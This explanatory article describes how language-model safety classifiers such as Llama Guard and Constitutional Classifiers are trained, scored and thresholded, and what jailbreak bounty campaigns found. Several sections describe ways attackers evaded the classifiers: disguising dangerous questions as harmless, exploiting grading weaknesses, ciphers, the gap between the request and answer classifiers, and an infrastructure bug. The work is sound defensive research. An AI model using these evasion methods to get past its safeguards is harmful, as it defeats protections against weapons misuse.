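# Safety classifiers for language models and the red-teaming bounties that validate them

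## What safety classifiers and jailbreak bounties are

A safety classifier is a trained model that scores text for harmfulness and blocks text that scores above a set threshold. AI companies place these classifiers around large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mainly to stop them from helping with chemical weapons, biological weapons or cyberattacks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to produce output its safeguards should block. A jailbreak bounty is a campaign in which developers invite people to attack a classifier and pay those who succeed, to find out how well it resists jailbreaks.

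The classifier is usually a language model, smaller than the one it protects (the guarded model). Meta released an early example, Llama Guard, in 2023. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls its design Constitutional Classifiers and has published two technical papers on it, so much of the public evidence about the method comes from a company describing its own product.

### The path of a request

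*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a layout with one classifier on each side of the guarded model. Suppose a user types a chemistry question. The input classifier scores the question on its own. If the score is above the threshold, the system blocks the request. Otherwise, the question goes to the guarded model, which may still refuse because its developer trained it to turn down certain kinds of requests.

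If the model does answer, the output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it. Language models write in tokens, each a short word or part of one, and after every token the classifier updates its estimate of whether the complete answer will be harmful. If an estimate passes the threshold, the system cuts the answer off mid-sentence. Until then, the user sees the text as it is written. Scoring every token lets users see words immediately, as they expect from a chatbot, whereas checking the whole answer first would make the system feel slow. The drawback is that users keep any text that appeared before the cutoff.

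Products differ in what they do after a classifier blocks a request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, handles requests that trigger its biology classifier. Instead of refusing, the system sends the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability, and the user gets that model's answer.

The screening process has also changed since the first paper. A classifier given only the answer can miss harm that is visible only alongside the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request that led to it. Running a large classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, so a lighter one scores all traffic first and forwards only suspicious exchanges (about a tenth of traffic, in one version)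 to the larger one. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms, because each one uses some extra compute but blocks nobody. In the final design, this stage is a linear probe, a small classifier that works on the guarded model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes on its way to each token) instead of on its text.

Wherever the classifier sits, someone has to choose a threshold that trades off missing harmful exchanges against blocking legitimate ones. Much of biology is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge serves medicine and weapons. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A strict threshold blocks pharmacologists as well as people trying to make poisons. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and loosened the classifier two months later.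 Cunningham and colleagues, by contrast, report a refusal rate (the share of ordinary traffic that the classifier blocks) of 0.05%, or one exchange in 2,000. Any claim that a classifier is hard to beat should include its refusal rate, because a classifier could stop every attack by blocking everything.

### Why add a classifier to a model that already refuses

A model's trained refusals often fail when people try to get around them. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes a test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, including many of the most effective attacks then known. 86% of the prompts worked against a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers, compared with 4.4% when classifiers were added to the same model. The difference is large, but the developer supplied a fixed set of prompts, and an attacker who adjusts to what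 gets blocked is harder to stop.

Why does the refusal training leak so badly? Kumari, in *Explained*, a newspaper primer on jailbreaks, puts it down to a gap between two aims. Developers train a model to follow instructions and also to refuse harmful ones, and a jailbreak presents a harmful request so that the first tendency wins. A classifier is free of that particular conflict. It writes no answers and produces only a score, so an attacker cannot appeal to its helpfulness in the same way. (It can still make mistakes, and an attacker can still go looking for them.)

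A small classifier is also practical because a developer can retrain it without changing the large model behind it. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology blocking in August 2026 without having to change the model itself. Its staff rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written list of permitted and forbidden content they use to generate training examples, and retrained the classifier. In the company's own testing, biology requests then fell back to the weaker model about 85% less often.

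Sharma and colleagues compare the combined system to slices of Swiss cheese, where an attack gets through only if the holes line up. An attacker must find wording that passes the input classifier, gets the guarded model to answer, and produces an answer that passes the output classifier. How much this helps depends on how differently the layers fail. Two classifiers that learned from similar examples may share blind spots, in which case the second adds little. For Fable 5, Anthropic also uses safeguards that do not depend on catching dangerous text during the conversation, including limits on who gets access and monitoring for misuse after the conversation has ended.

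### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks vary widely in what they give an attacker, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts them by reach. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent, which it calls a safety margin. It counts a jailbreak as minor if it only recovers an innocent answer that the classifier should ideally have allowed. A narrow jailbreak unlocks little beyond one specific behaviour, and it can be harmful if that behaviour is harmful. A universal jailbreak is one method that works on most or all forbidden questions in a domain.

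Organisations define a "universal" jailbreak differently. FAR.AI, an AI research nonprofit, requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares such a jailbreak to a reusable key. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has asked for one prompt that gets a model to answer all five questions on a list. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, grades breadth on a scale. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, its draft rating for cyber jailbreaks runs from zero, for a method that works on a single action or target, to three, for one that works on unrelated kinds of attack without redesign.

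Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because of the attacker they have in mind. Sharma and colleagues consider a person without scientific training who wants to carry out a long technical process, and they set out what a model would have to supply for that person to get much further than before. The answers must be reliable, because a non-expert cannot check them. They must also cover the great majority of the questions that come up along the way and be far more detailed and specific than a general reference work.

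A jailbreak must be reliable to get someone through a process with many steps. If a process has ten steps that each need one good answer, and a jailbreak gets a good answer half the time, independently at each step, the chance of getting all ten is one in 1,024. At a success rate of 95% per question, the chance is about 60%. These figures are only illustrative, because real attackers can ask again and real steps are not independent. But asking again is of limited help to a novice who gets three different answers and cannot tell which is right.

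Cyber misuse is similar in some ways, since an intrusion often takes several stages. Anthropic notes that when harm depends on completing several steps, a broader jailbreak technique is more likely to cover all of them. A broad technique also lets an attacker repeat the attack on many targets.

The argument for focusing on universal jailbreaks applies much better to a novice with a long task than to an expert with a short one. A trained chemist who is stuck on one step needs one answer, and a narrow jailbreak might supply it. In computer security, a single output can be dangerous. Anthropic's draft severity scale lets graders raise the rating of a narrow or unreliable technique if, for example, it has turned up a new and critical flaw in widely used software. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* warns that more limited jailbreaks aimed at high-risk domains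 are still dangerous. Governments may also act before anyone finds a universal jailbreak. The US export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026 followed a report of a bypass that Anthropic itself classed as minor.

### Red-teaming and bounties

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. OpenAI describes its red teamers in biology as people who try to get past all of its defences together, as a determined and well-resourced adversary might. It also admits that this work is hard to staff, because most people who are good at breaking models cannot judge whether an answer about biology is dangerous, and most biologists have no practice at breaking models. A fixed list of forbidden questions partly solves this problem, because the attacker only needs to get the questions answered, and another person or a program can judge whether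 the answers would be useful.

A jailbreak bounty pays outsiders who find ways around a model's safeguards. The idea comes from software, where companies have long rewarded people for reporting security flaws. Anthropic runs its programme through HackerOne, a platform for such bug bounties. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) requires participants to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Accepted applicants receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a model protected by the company's latest classifiers. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

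OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) similarly offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that would get all five biosafety questions answered from a fresh chat without setting off the moderation system. In July 2026 the company made the programme ongoing and doubled the reward (OpenAI, *Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026).

A bounty for language models has two purposes. The first, familiar from software, is to find and close holes, although Anthropic concedes that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. The second is to produce evidence of how well the safeguards work. Anthropic lists continuous assessment of its safeguards among the programme's aims, and a campaign in which nobody wins contributes to that assessment too. The prize money is meant to make people search hard, which matters even if the company never pays it out, because a failed search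 is very weak evidence if hardly anyone searched.

### Two grounds for trust

People can trust a component their safety depends on because they know how it works or because they have seen capable people fail to break it. An engineer who approves a footbridge knows the strength of the steel and the dimensions of the beams, and can calculate what load the bridge will carry before anybody walks on it. Testing laboratories rate safes by giving skilled testers a set of tools and a time limit and seeing whether the door holds. The rating doesn't require a theory of every possible burglary, but it covers only those tools and that length of time.

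A classifier can be judged by inspection, which means examining how it reaches its decisions, or by testing from outside, which means sending it text and recording what it blocks. Most engineered things get some of both. Safety classifiers get very little inspection because, although their developers can look at every number inside one, nobody can work out from those numbers which requests will slip past. Sharma and colleagues point out that anyone who reads the constitution can see the classifier's intended behaviour. That is useful, but it doesn't show whether the classifier behaves as intended.

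Confidence in today's classifiers therefore rests mainly on the second ground. Sharma and colleagues support their central claim with more than 3,000 estimated hours of red-teaming, and Cunningham and colleagues support theirs with more than 1,700. Neither group shows by analyzing the trained classifier that it would withstand attacks. The organizations that do the testing are fairly cautious about what it establishes. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for two of the four models it tested, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says this is "not a certificate of safety".

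If paid attackers work on a classifier for weeks and find no jailbreak, we need to know which attackers and questions that result covers, and for how long it holds. If somebody later finds a jailbreak, outside the bounty or after release, we also need to know whether the campaign should have caught the weakness or never claimed to rule it out.

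## How a safety classifier is trained and which parts of it can be read

Developers usually make a safety classifier by fine-tuning an existing language model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples, until it can sort harmful text from acceptable text. They differ mainly in where they get the examples and how they turn the model's output into a score.

### Llama Guard

Before Llama Guard, a company could filter a chatbot with the tools that websites use to moderate comments. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) objected in *Llama Guard* that these tools applied one fixed policy, ran on small models and did not distinguish between a user asking for something and a chatbot supplying it. Their team at Meta instead fine-tuned a general language model, the smallest version of Llama 2, which has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

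Llama Guard takes as input a single block of text containing a list of hazard categories, an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot, the conversation, and a description of the expected output. The original list had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled drugs, self-harm, and other criminal planning. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the categories that the text violates. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and "safe" and "unsafe" are each one token in Llama 2's vocabulary, so a developer can use the probability of "unsafe" as a score and set a threshold on it.

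To build the training data, the team took 13,997 prompts from a dataset that Anthropic had published, had a Llama model write a mix of compliant and refusing answers, and asked Meta's in-house red team to label every prompt and answer. There were 3,915 prompts about criminal planning but only 166 in the weapons category, which included chemical and biological weapons.

For some examples, the team deleted the category that the text violated from the list and changed the label to "safe". They did this so that the model would apply whatever list it was given and another company could substitute its own policy. It worked fairly well on a test set built around OpenAI's moderation policy, where Llama Guard scored 0.847 without any training on that policy, against 0.856 for OpenAI's own tool (1 would be perfect). On Meta's test set it scored 0.945. Inan and colleagues warn that the training data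 was almost all English, and that someone could plant text in a conversation that the classifier treats as an instruction.

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists Llama Guard 4 as its latest safeguard model. The model has 12 billion parameters, accepts images as well as text, and uses 14 hazard categories. NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, which carries Meta's documentation for the model, dates the release to April 2025. On Meta's in-house English test, the model caught 69% of violating answers and wrongly flagged 11% of acceptable ones. Across seven other languages, it caught 43% and wrongly flagged 3%. These false-alarm figures are hard to compare with a refusal rate on ordinary traffic, because a test set built to cover hazard categories probably contains far more borderline text. Llama Guard 4 also has to detect a much broader range of content than a classifier for weapons questions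 alone.

### From a constitution to training examples

Labelling by hand is slow, and a developer has to repeat it whenever the policy changes. Constitutional Classifiers replace most of this work with generated examples. Sharma and colleagues published one of their constitutions, on chemical weapons. Its short forbidden part covers conversations about acquiring, producing, formulating or weaponising any chemical on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and about ways of getting around export controls and suppliers' checks.

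The permitted part is much longer. It includes the chemistry of baking and school laboratory work, but also crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money or running a Ponzi scheme. A chemical-weapons classifier should let those requests through and leave the guarded model to refuse them. Some entries share vocabulary with the forbidden part, such as purifying natural gas or developing release systems for a computer program. These presumably keep the classifier from treating words like "purify" and "release" as signs of a weapon.

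Adding examples from the permitted part improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%. Harmless examples help a classifier catch harmful text because they let the developer lower the threshold for blocking. The developer can only lower it until the classifier starts blocking too many ordinary conversations. If harmless chemistry gets high scores, the threshold has to stay high, and more attacks score below it.

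Once the constitution is written, a helpful-only model generates the examples. This is a language model trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones, so it will write the forbidden material that the classifier needs to learn from. It writes questions that span the categories, then harmful and harmless answers to each question. Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses, and refusals labeled "harmful" would teach the classifier to treat refusals as harmful, so another language model removes them.

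The developers then augment the data by translating and paraphrasing the examples, varying the instructions that come before the conversation, wrapping requests in known jailbreaks, and combining these changes. The meaning and the label stay the same while the wording changes, so the classifier has to learn something more general than particular phrases. Sharma and colleagues found that robustness generally rose with the number of transformations, the amount of data, and the size of the classifier.

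In automated red-teaming, developers give a helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and ask it for new ones, including attacks spread over long conversations. Adding this data to the training set helped the classifiers that Sharma and colleagues used in their bounty campaign. They left such data out when training their later chemical-weapons classifiers, because the examples labelled benign were too close to the forbidden categories and made the data noisy. They recommend checking that each generated attack gets a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, since training on poor attacks can make a classifier worse.

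Finally, the developers add harmless conversations to reduce false alarms. Sharma and colleagues collected theirs from contractors rather than users.

### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

The input classifier works much like Llama Guard. A template describes the task, includes the conversation, and ends with an unfinished sentence about whether the dialogue was harmful. The score comes from the model's probabilities for the next words. The published template also instructs the classifier to flag any attempt to teach the guarded model a cipher, whatever the message says. The output classifier never receives the request, so it could not interpret an answer written in a code set up in the request.

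The output classifier must produce a score at every token, so Sharma and colleagues gave it a value head, a small extra layer that turns the model's activations at each token into a single number. This number, called a logit, can take any value, and the sigmoid function, written σ, converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. In tests, both classifiers were more accurate when they predicted the next word than when they used a value head. The team accepted the lower accuracy in the output classifier because a value head made it simpler to score an answer while the guarded model was still writing it.

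The later classifiers started from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant. Starting from a finished assistant gave worse results, probably because its training had already given it a standard of harm that may not match the constitution. For example, it may classify all talk of explosives as harmful when the constitution forbids only chemical weapons.

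During training, the value head has to predict from each partial answer whether the whole answer is harmful. For an answer of *T* tokens with label *y* (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), training minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(y, t_{1:T}) = \lambda \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

The term on the left is the ordinary next-token loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text itself. Including it makes overfitting less likely, and the constant λ sets its weight. The sum on the right adds a cross-entropy penalty at every token. If *p* is the probability the classifier gives that the answer is harmful, the penalty is −ln *p* for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − *p*) for a harmless one. For a harmful answer, the penalty is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1.

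One could plug in the value head's probability at each token directly. But a single score above the threshold costs the user the rest of the answer, however innocent it would have been. Sharma and colleagues therefore also use a running maximum, the highest probability so far:

$$p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'}) = \max_{\tau \le T'} \sigma(z_\tau)$$

where *z* is the logit at each token.

A hypothetical classifier blocks pancake recipes at a score threshold of 0.60. The model it guards begins to write "Pancakes are popular worldwide. First, whisk two eggs into the flour." The scores below are invented, and for simplicity each word counts as one token.

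| Word | Score | Running maximum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancakes | 0.15 | 0.15 | shown |
| are | 0.12 | 0.15 | shown |
| popular | 0.08 | 0.15 | shown |
| worldwide | 0.06 | 0.15 | shown |
| First | 0.20 | 0.20 | shown |
| whisk | 0.45 | 0.45 | shown |
| two | 0.52 | 0.52 | shown |
| eggs | 0.68 | 0.68 | cut |

The user is left with "Pancakes are popular worldwide. First, whisk two".

The running maximum has its effect during training. Suppose the word "eggs" also scores 0.68 in a harmless passage about the history of pancakes, and the next word scores 0.10. If the scores are used directly, the penalty at that next word is only 0.11. With the running maximum, the probability stays at 0.68, so the penalty is 1.14 at that word and at least as high at every later word. Training therefore discourages isolated spikes, each of which would end a harmless answer.

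Each correction now reaches the model only through the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable. Sharma and colleagues start with the direct scores and shift gradually to the running maximum, completing the change three-quarters of the way through training.

An output classifier can correctly flag an answer but stop it only after harmful text has been shown. To measure how often this happens, the team took 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts and cut each one where the output classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases (1.17%), the text before the cut was harmful by itself. A language model judged this by comparing the fragments with a helpful-only model's answers, so the figure depends on the grader's accuracy.

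### Choosing the thresholds

Sharma and colleagues chose thresholds by trying combinations of input and output thresholds and keeping the pair that caught the most attacks within set limits on false alarms. They measured false alarms on WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and on OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusal. For multi-turn WildChat conversations, for example, the limit was an increase of half a percentage point in the share of harmless queries blocked.

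On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the resulting system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. An earlier prototype, tuned to prioritize resisting attacks over almost everything else, had refused about 44% of traffic.

An average over all traffic can hide a high rate of wrongly blocked requests for a few users. The same system wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, which is much more advanced. Larger classifiers generally wrongly blocked fewer questions, which suggests that the smaller ones lacked the chemistry knowledge to distinguish hard questions from dangerous ones.

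### Why Anthropic redesigned the system

The first design judged the request and the answer separately, so it could miss harm that is visible only when the two are read together. For example, nobody can tell whether the answer "Use the second one, and double the amount" is harmful without knowing what the person asked. A request can also look ordinary until the answer shows how the model understood it. Further testing revealed attacks that exploited this gap, which the input classifier's cipher rule had only partly covered.

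Llama Guard avoided part of the problem from the start, because Meta requires developers to include the user's message for context whenever the classifier judges an answer. The exchange classifier applies the same principle while checking text as it appears. Cunningham and colleagues found that their input classifier could do this without special training. It scores the request first, then continues through the answer in small batches of tokens.

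The system stores its computations on the request and reuses them for each batch. Repeating them every time would take a prohibitive amount of computation because requests can be long. In a sample of Claude.ai traffic that Sharma and colleagues analysed, the average input was about 19,300 tokens long and the average answer about 600.

Red-teamers found serious weaknesses in the exchange classifier about half as often per query as in the older design. But the exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run, because a larger model had to check the answers.

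#### The two-stage cascade

To reduce the compute required, Cunningham and colleagues put a light classifier in front of the large one. In their first version, the light classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed about a tenth of traffic on to it. The cascade therefore used about 43% (1/3 + 1/10) of the compute needed to run the large classifier on every exchange.

The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but some of that saving came from newer models and other engineering improvements. The light classifier accounted for 77% of the remaining compute, so the obvious next step was to replace it with something that needed even less.

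#### The linear probe

At every token, a linear probe multiplies each of the guarded model's activations by a learned weight, adds up the results, and treats the total as a logit. This takes almost no extra computation because the guarded model has already computed the activations. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues using Google's open Gemma 3 models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running a separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion.

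When the probe replaces the light classifier, the large classifier accounts for almost all of the remaining compute. It now handles about 5.5% of traffic, which works out to 0.055 units per exchange instead of 0.43, consistent with the eightfold reduction reported in the paper. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic says the system adds roughly 1% to the compute for serving Claude Opus 4.

A simple probe's scores jump from token to token. Cunningham and colleagues smooth them by averaging the logits over the last 16 tokens during training. In use, they switch to a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it only requires storing one number between tokens. If three neighbouring tokens have logits of −3, 1 and −3, the middle one alone corresponds to a probability of 0.73, enough to set off many alarms. Their average is about −1.7, which corresponds to a probability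 of 0.16.

They also changed the loss. In the pancake example, a recipe and a history of pancakes might both open with "Pancakes are popular worldwide." If the two texts are equally common in the training data, a cross-entropy penalty on every token pushes the score for that shared opening towards 0.5, although nothing in it is forbidden. The new loss weights each token by how harmful the probe already rates the text at that point:

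$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} w_t \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the smoothed logit at token *t*, and τ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores (the team used τ = 1). If the smoothed logits at three tokens are −4, −4 and 2, the last one gets more than 99% of the weight. The probe can therefore give a harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty, even when the text later becomes harmful. A confident false alarm in a harmless text still gets nearly all the weight and a large penalty.

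The team tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not used in training. Smoothing and weighting each helped, and combining them worked best. The combination also beat the first paper's gradual shift to a running maximum. The resulting probe performed almost as well as a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, but it flagged more harmless science questions, which is a good reason not to let it block anything by itself.

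#### The final score

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to the large classifier and combines the two logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55 \cdot z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45 \cdot z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Only exchanges that the probe escalates get this combined score. Because the formula averages logits rather than probabilities, a very confident component can outweigh a mildly confident one. Suppose the probe gives a harmless exchange a logit of 1 (a probability of 0.73) and the classifier gives it −6 (0.002). The combined logit is 0.55 − 2.70 = −2.15, a probability of about 0.10, and the answer continues. Averaging the probabilities with the same weights would have given 0.40.

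Cunningham and colleagues compared how different classifiers ranked the same jailbreak attempts to check whether the two components make different mistakes. The probe's rankings agreed less with those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers' rankings agreed with each other, although all of them were trained on similar data. The team chose the best weights for each pair using the same test data it reported results on, which somewhat overstates how well the combination performs. Equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the large classifier, so the benefit of combining them does not seem to depend on careful tuning.

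Anthropic describes the new refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. That comparison probably overstates the redesign's effect. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their own tests, it refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the like-for-like drop is closer to a third. The exchange classifier and the first cascade refused slightly less than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The reduction in compute is much clearer, since the final system needs 3.5% as much as the rebuilt older design.

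### What can be read and what cannot

A developer who wants to know what a finished classifier will block can consult quite a lot of material:

| Part | What a reader finds | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Lists of forbidden and permitted content in plain language | Whether the trained classifier follows them |
| Training data | Every example and its label | How the classifier treats text unlike the examples |
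| Training procedure | The loss, the settings and the code | Which rule the model learned from the examples |
| Thresholds and score weights | A handful of numbers | Which texts score above the threshold |
| Learned parameters | Up to billions of numbers | Where the boundary between blocked and allowed text lies |

Outsiders can read less than this because Sharma and colleagues published an example constitution and the input classifier's template but withheld other details for security.

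The intended behaviour can be read in the constitution, but the constitution affects the classifier only through training data. A helpful-only model turns it into examples, another model filters them, and training fits the classifier's billions of parameters to the remaining examples. The probe is one step further removed because its training labels came from another trained classifier, though labels taken directly from the synthetic data worked about as well. Any of these steps can make the actual behaviour differ from the intended behaviour, and the difference can't be found by reading the constitution.

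A classifier can block far more than its constitution forbids. The constitution forbids a narrow set of conversations about chemical weapons, but the classifier blocked a quarter of the GPQA exam questions, and Sharma and colleagues count those blocks as false alarms. They had to run the questions to find this out, because nobody could have learned it from the constitution.

The output classifier also did better against attacks that used unfamiliar techniques than against those that used familiar ones, which its developers had not expected. They later offered two explanations. The output classifier had not trained on the familiar techniques in the way the input classifier had, so the distinction mattered less for it. The unfamiliar attacks may also have made the guarded model write worse answers, which looked more suspicious. Both explanations are plausible, but they are still hypotheses,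 even though the team had access to all of the classifier's parameters.

A threshold is also readable only in a limited sense. Anyone can understand the number 0.60, but its meaning depends on the scores, which come from the part of the classifier that nobody can read. The developers therefore set thresholds by measuring how they affect real conversations and known attacks.

The probe is the simplest component, since its rule is just a weighted sum. Even so, knowing the weights doesn't tell a reader which prompts will produce a low total, because that depends on the activations of a much larger model. (Whether a probe gives any real understanding of the guarded model is a separate and disputed matter.)

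Errors in readable code can also go unnoticed until an attacker exposes them. One apparent universal jailbreak in the first bounty campaign turned out to be a deployment error in such code, which let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

Publishing a classifier's parameters does not show where it fails either. Anyone can download Llama Guard 4 and inspect its 12 billion parameters, but Meta's own account of the model's failures consists of error rates on test sets and general warnings about languages, missing knowledge and adversarial prompts.

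## How the bounty campaigns were run and what they found

Anthropic has run bounties on its classifiers since 2024 and has published detailed results from several. OpenAI has announced four bounty rounds on biology and has published little beyond the rules. Most of the public record therefore comes from Anthropic, and it covers a series of different classifier systems.

### Anthropic's first programme

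Anthropic announced the programme in summer 2024 in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* and ran it with HackerOne. Sharma and colleagues report 800 applications. Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus scored applicants' written answers for effort, skill and ethics, and the company admitted the highest scorers. It invited 405 people in all, including university professors, contractors experienced in red-teaming language models, and newcomers. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 of them were active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

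Participants received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with a description of how the system was built. They had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer the questions despite prototype input and output classifiers. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as a typical answer from a helpful-only model. Payment rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000 per report. For most of the programme, participants could learn which answers had passed and resubmit once. Sharma and colleagues consider this generous to the attackers, since a novice outside the programme would have nobody to mark the answers.

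The programme ran for about two months and paid out $95,000. To estimate how many hours participants worked, the researchers divided the usage logs into short, equal intervals and counted those in which each participant sent a query. They chose the interval length that best matched the hours 69 participants had reported in a survey. This gave 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's headline figure of more than 3,000 hours is a cautious one, taken from the bottom of that interval, but the whole estimate will be too high if participants overstated their hours. On the central estimate, Anthropic paid about $20 per hour of red-teaming.

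Participants sent in 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions with at least half the detail a helpful-only model gives. Anthropic discarded 28 reports because they did not qualify, were off topic or duplicated a later submission. Of the remaining 85, nine answered more than six questions at half detail. No report answered more than five in as much detail as the helpful-only model.

A real attacker could use different jailbreaks for different questions, so Sharma and colleagues also pooled each participant's reports. By the stricter standard, the most successful participant got answers to six questions. Participants got an answer to the hardest question in only four reports and to the easiest in more than 30, so a different ten questions could have produced a noticeably better or worse result for the same classifier.

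In most of the successful reports, participants reworded a dangerous question until it sounded harmless, or got very long answers that happened to cover many of the expected points. None of the successful reports used well-known jailbreaks that work on unguarded models while keeping the harmful request explicit. Sharma and colleagues conclude that participants had mostly found weaknesses in the grading, and that many high-scoring answers would have been much less useful than their scores implied.

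Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected to the emphasis on universal jailbreaks. Willison (2025) would have counted a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions as a sign of worrying gaps. The paper reports such partial successes, and Anthropic paid for them, but the paper's headline claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak leaves them out. Nine reports contained answers to most of the questions at half detail.

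The headline claim also excludes the report that benefited from the deployment error. That makes sense if the aim is to measure how well the classifier judges text, but an attacker can exploit a leak from either the classifier or the code around it. As a test of the whole system, the programme found a serious failure that analysing the classifier alone would have missed. Cunningham and colleagues later wrote that infrastructure bugs had created effective jailbreaks during their development and red-teaming, and they recommend testing the system end to end.

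### The system people attacked was not fit to ship

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary conversations, which probably made it much harder to get past. Attackers mainly tried to make dangerous questions sound ordinary, and this works less often against a classifier that also refuses many ordinary questions.

To get a usable product, Anthropic expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and trained smaller classifiers. The January 2025 paper therefore contains evidence about three systems, and each one faced a different kind of attack:

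| System | Weapons covered | Refusals on Claude.ai traffic | How Anthropic tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | About 44% | People attacked it for two months |
| Rebuilt version | Same as the prototype | About 1.74% | Replayed a sample of the participants' old queries |
| Deployable version | Chemical only | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | Ran machine-generated jailbreak prompts |

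Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the bounty queries. A helpful-only model gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. This rate was low even without safeguards, probably because participants had often changed a question's meaning while trying to disguise it. Training the model to refuse lowered the rate only to about 14%. Adding the prototype's input classifier cut it to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The rebuilt version lowered the rate further while refusing far less ordinary traffic.

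That is encouraging, but the participants had written those queries to beat the prototype. Nobody had studied the rebuilt version's responses to find its particular weaknesses, so the result may not be representative, as the paper acknowledges.

The deployable version cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to under 5% and raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The test included 5,681 prompts that used techniques missing from the classifiers' training data. No single technique got the model to answer all ten questions, but the prompts were fixed in advance.

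By the start of 2025, human attackers had tested Anthropic's prototype classifier, which was too strict to use, but the usable version had been tested only with automated attacks. The results from human attackers don't carry over to the usable version, because Anthropic made it usable partly by loosening it, and a looser classifier could let through attacks that the prototype would have stopped.

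### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic then let the public attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 3 to 10 February 2025. The challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough to pass. There was no prize money at first, but on the third day Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

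Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Its results chart shows 339 people passing the first level, so the participant count seems to leave out everyone who tried but didn't pass it.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four entrants did so in the last two days, and Anthropic paid them a total of $55,000, more than the $30,000 it had advertised. A two-person team, Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Hunter Senft-Grupp's jailbreak was a borderline case, because he had to supply parts of the answer to pass the last question and make substantial changes for some of the others. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* explains that the other two winners, Valen Tagliabue and Andres Aldana, combined several individual jailbreaks.

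All four winners of the challenge got detailed answers to all eight questions. The challenge is usually summarized as having produced one universal jailbreak, which is accurate under Anthropic's rules. Whether an attacker needs one method or several matters if the worry is that someone will publish a method anybody can reuse, but much less if the worry is a single patient attacker with a list of questions, who could switch methods whenever one stopped working.

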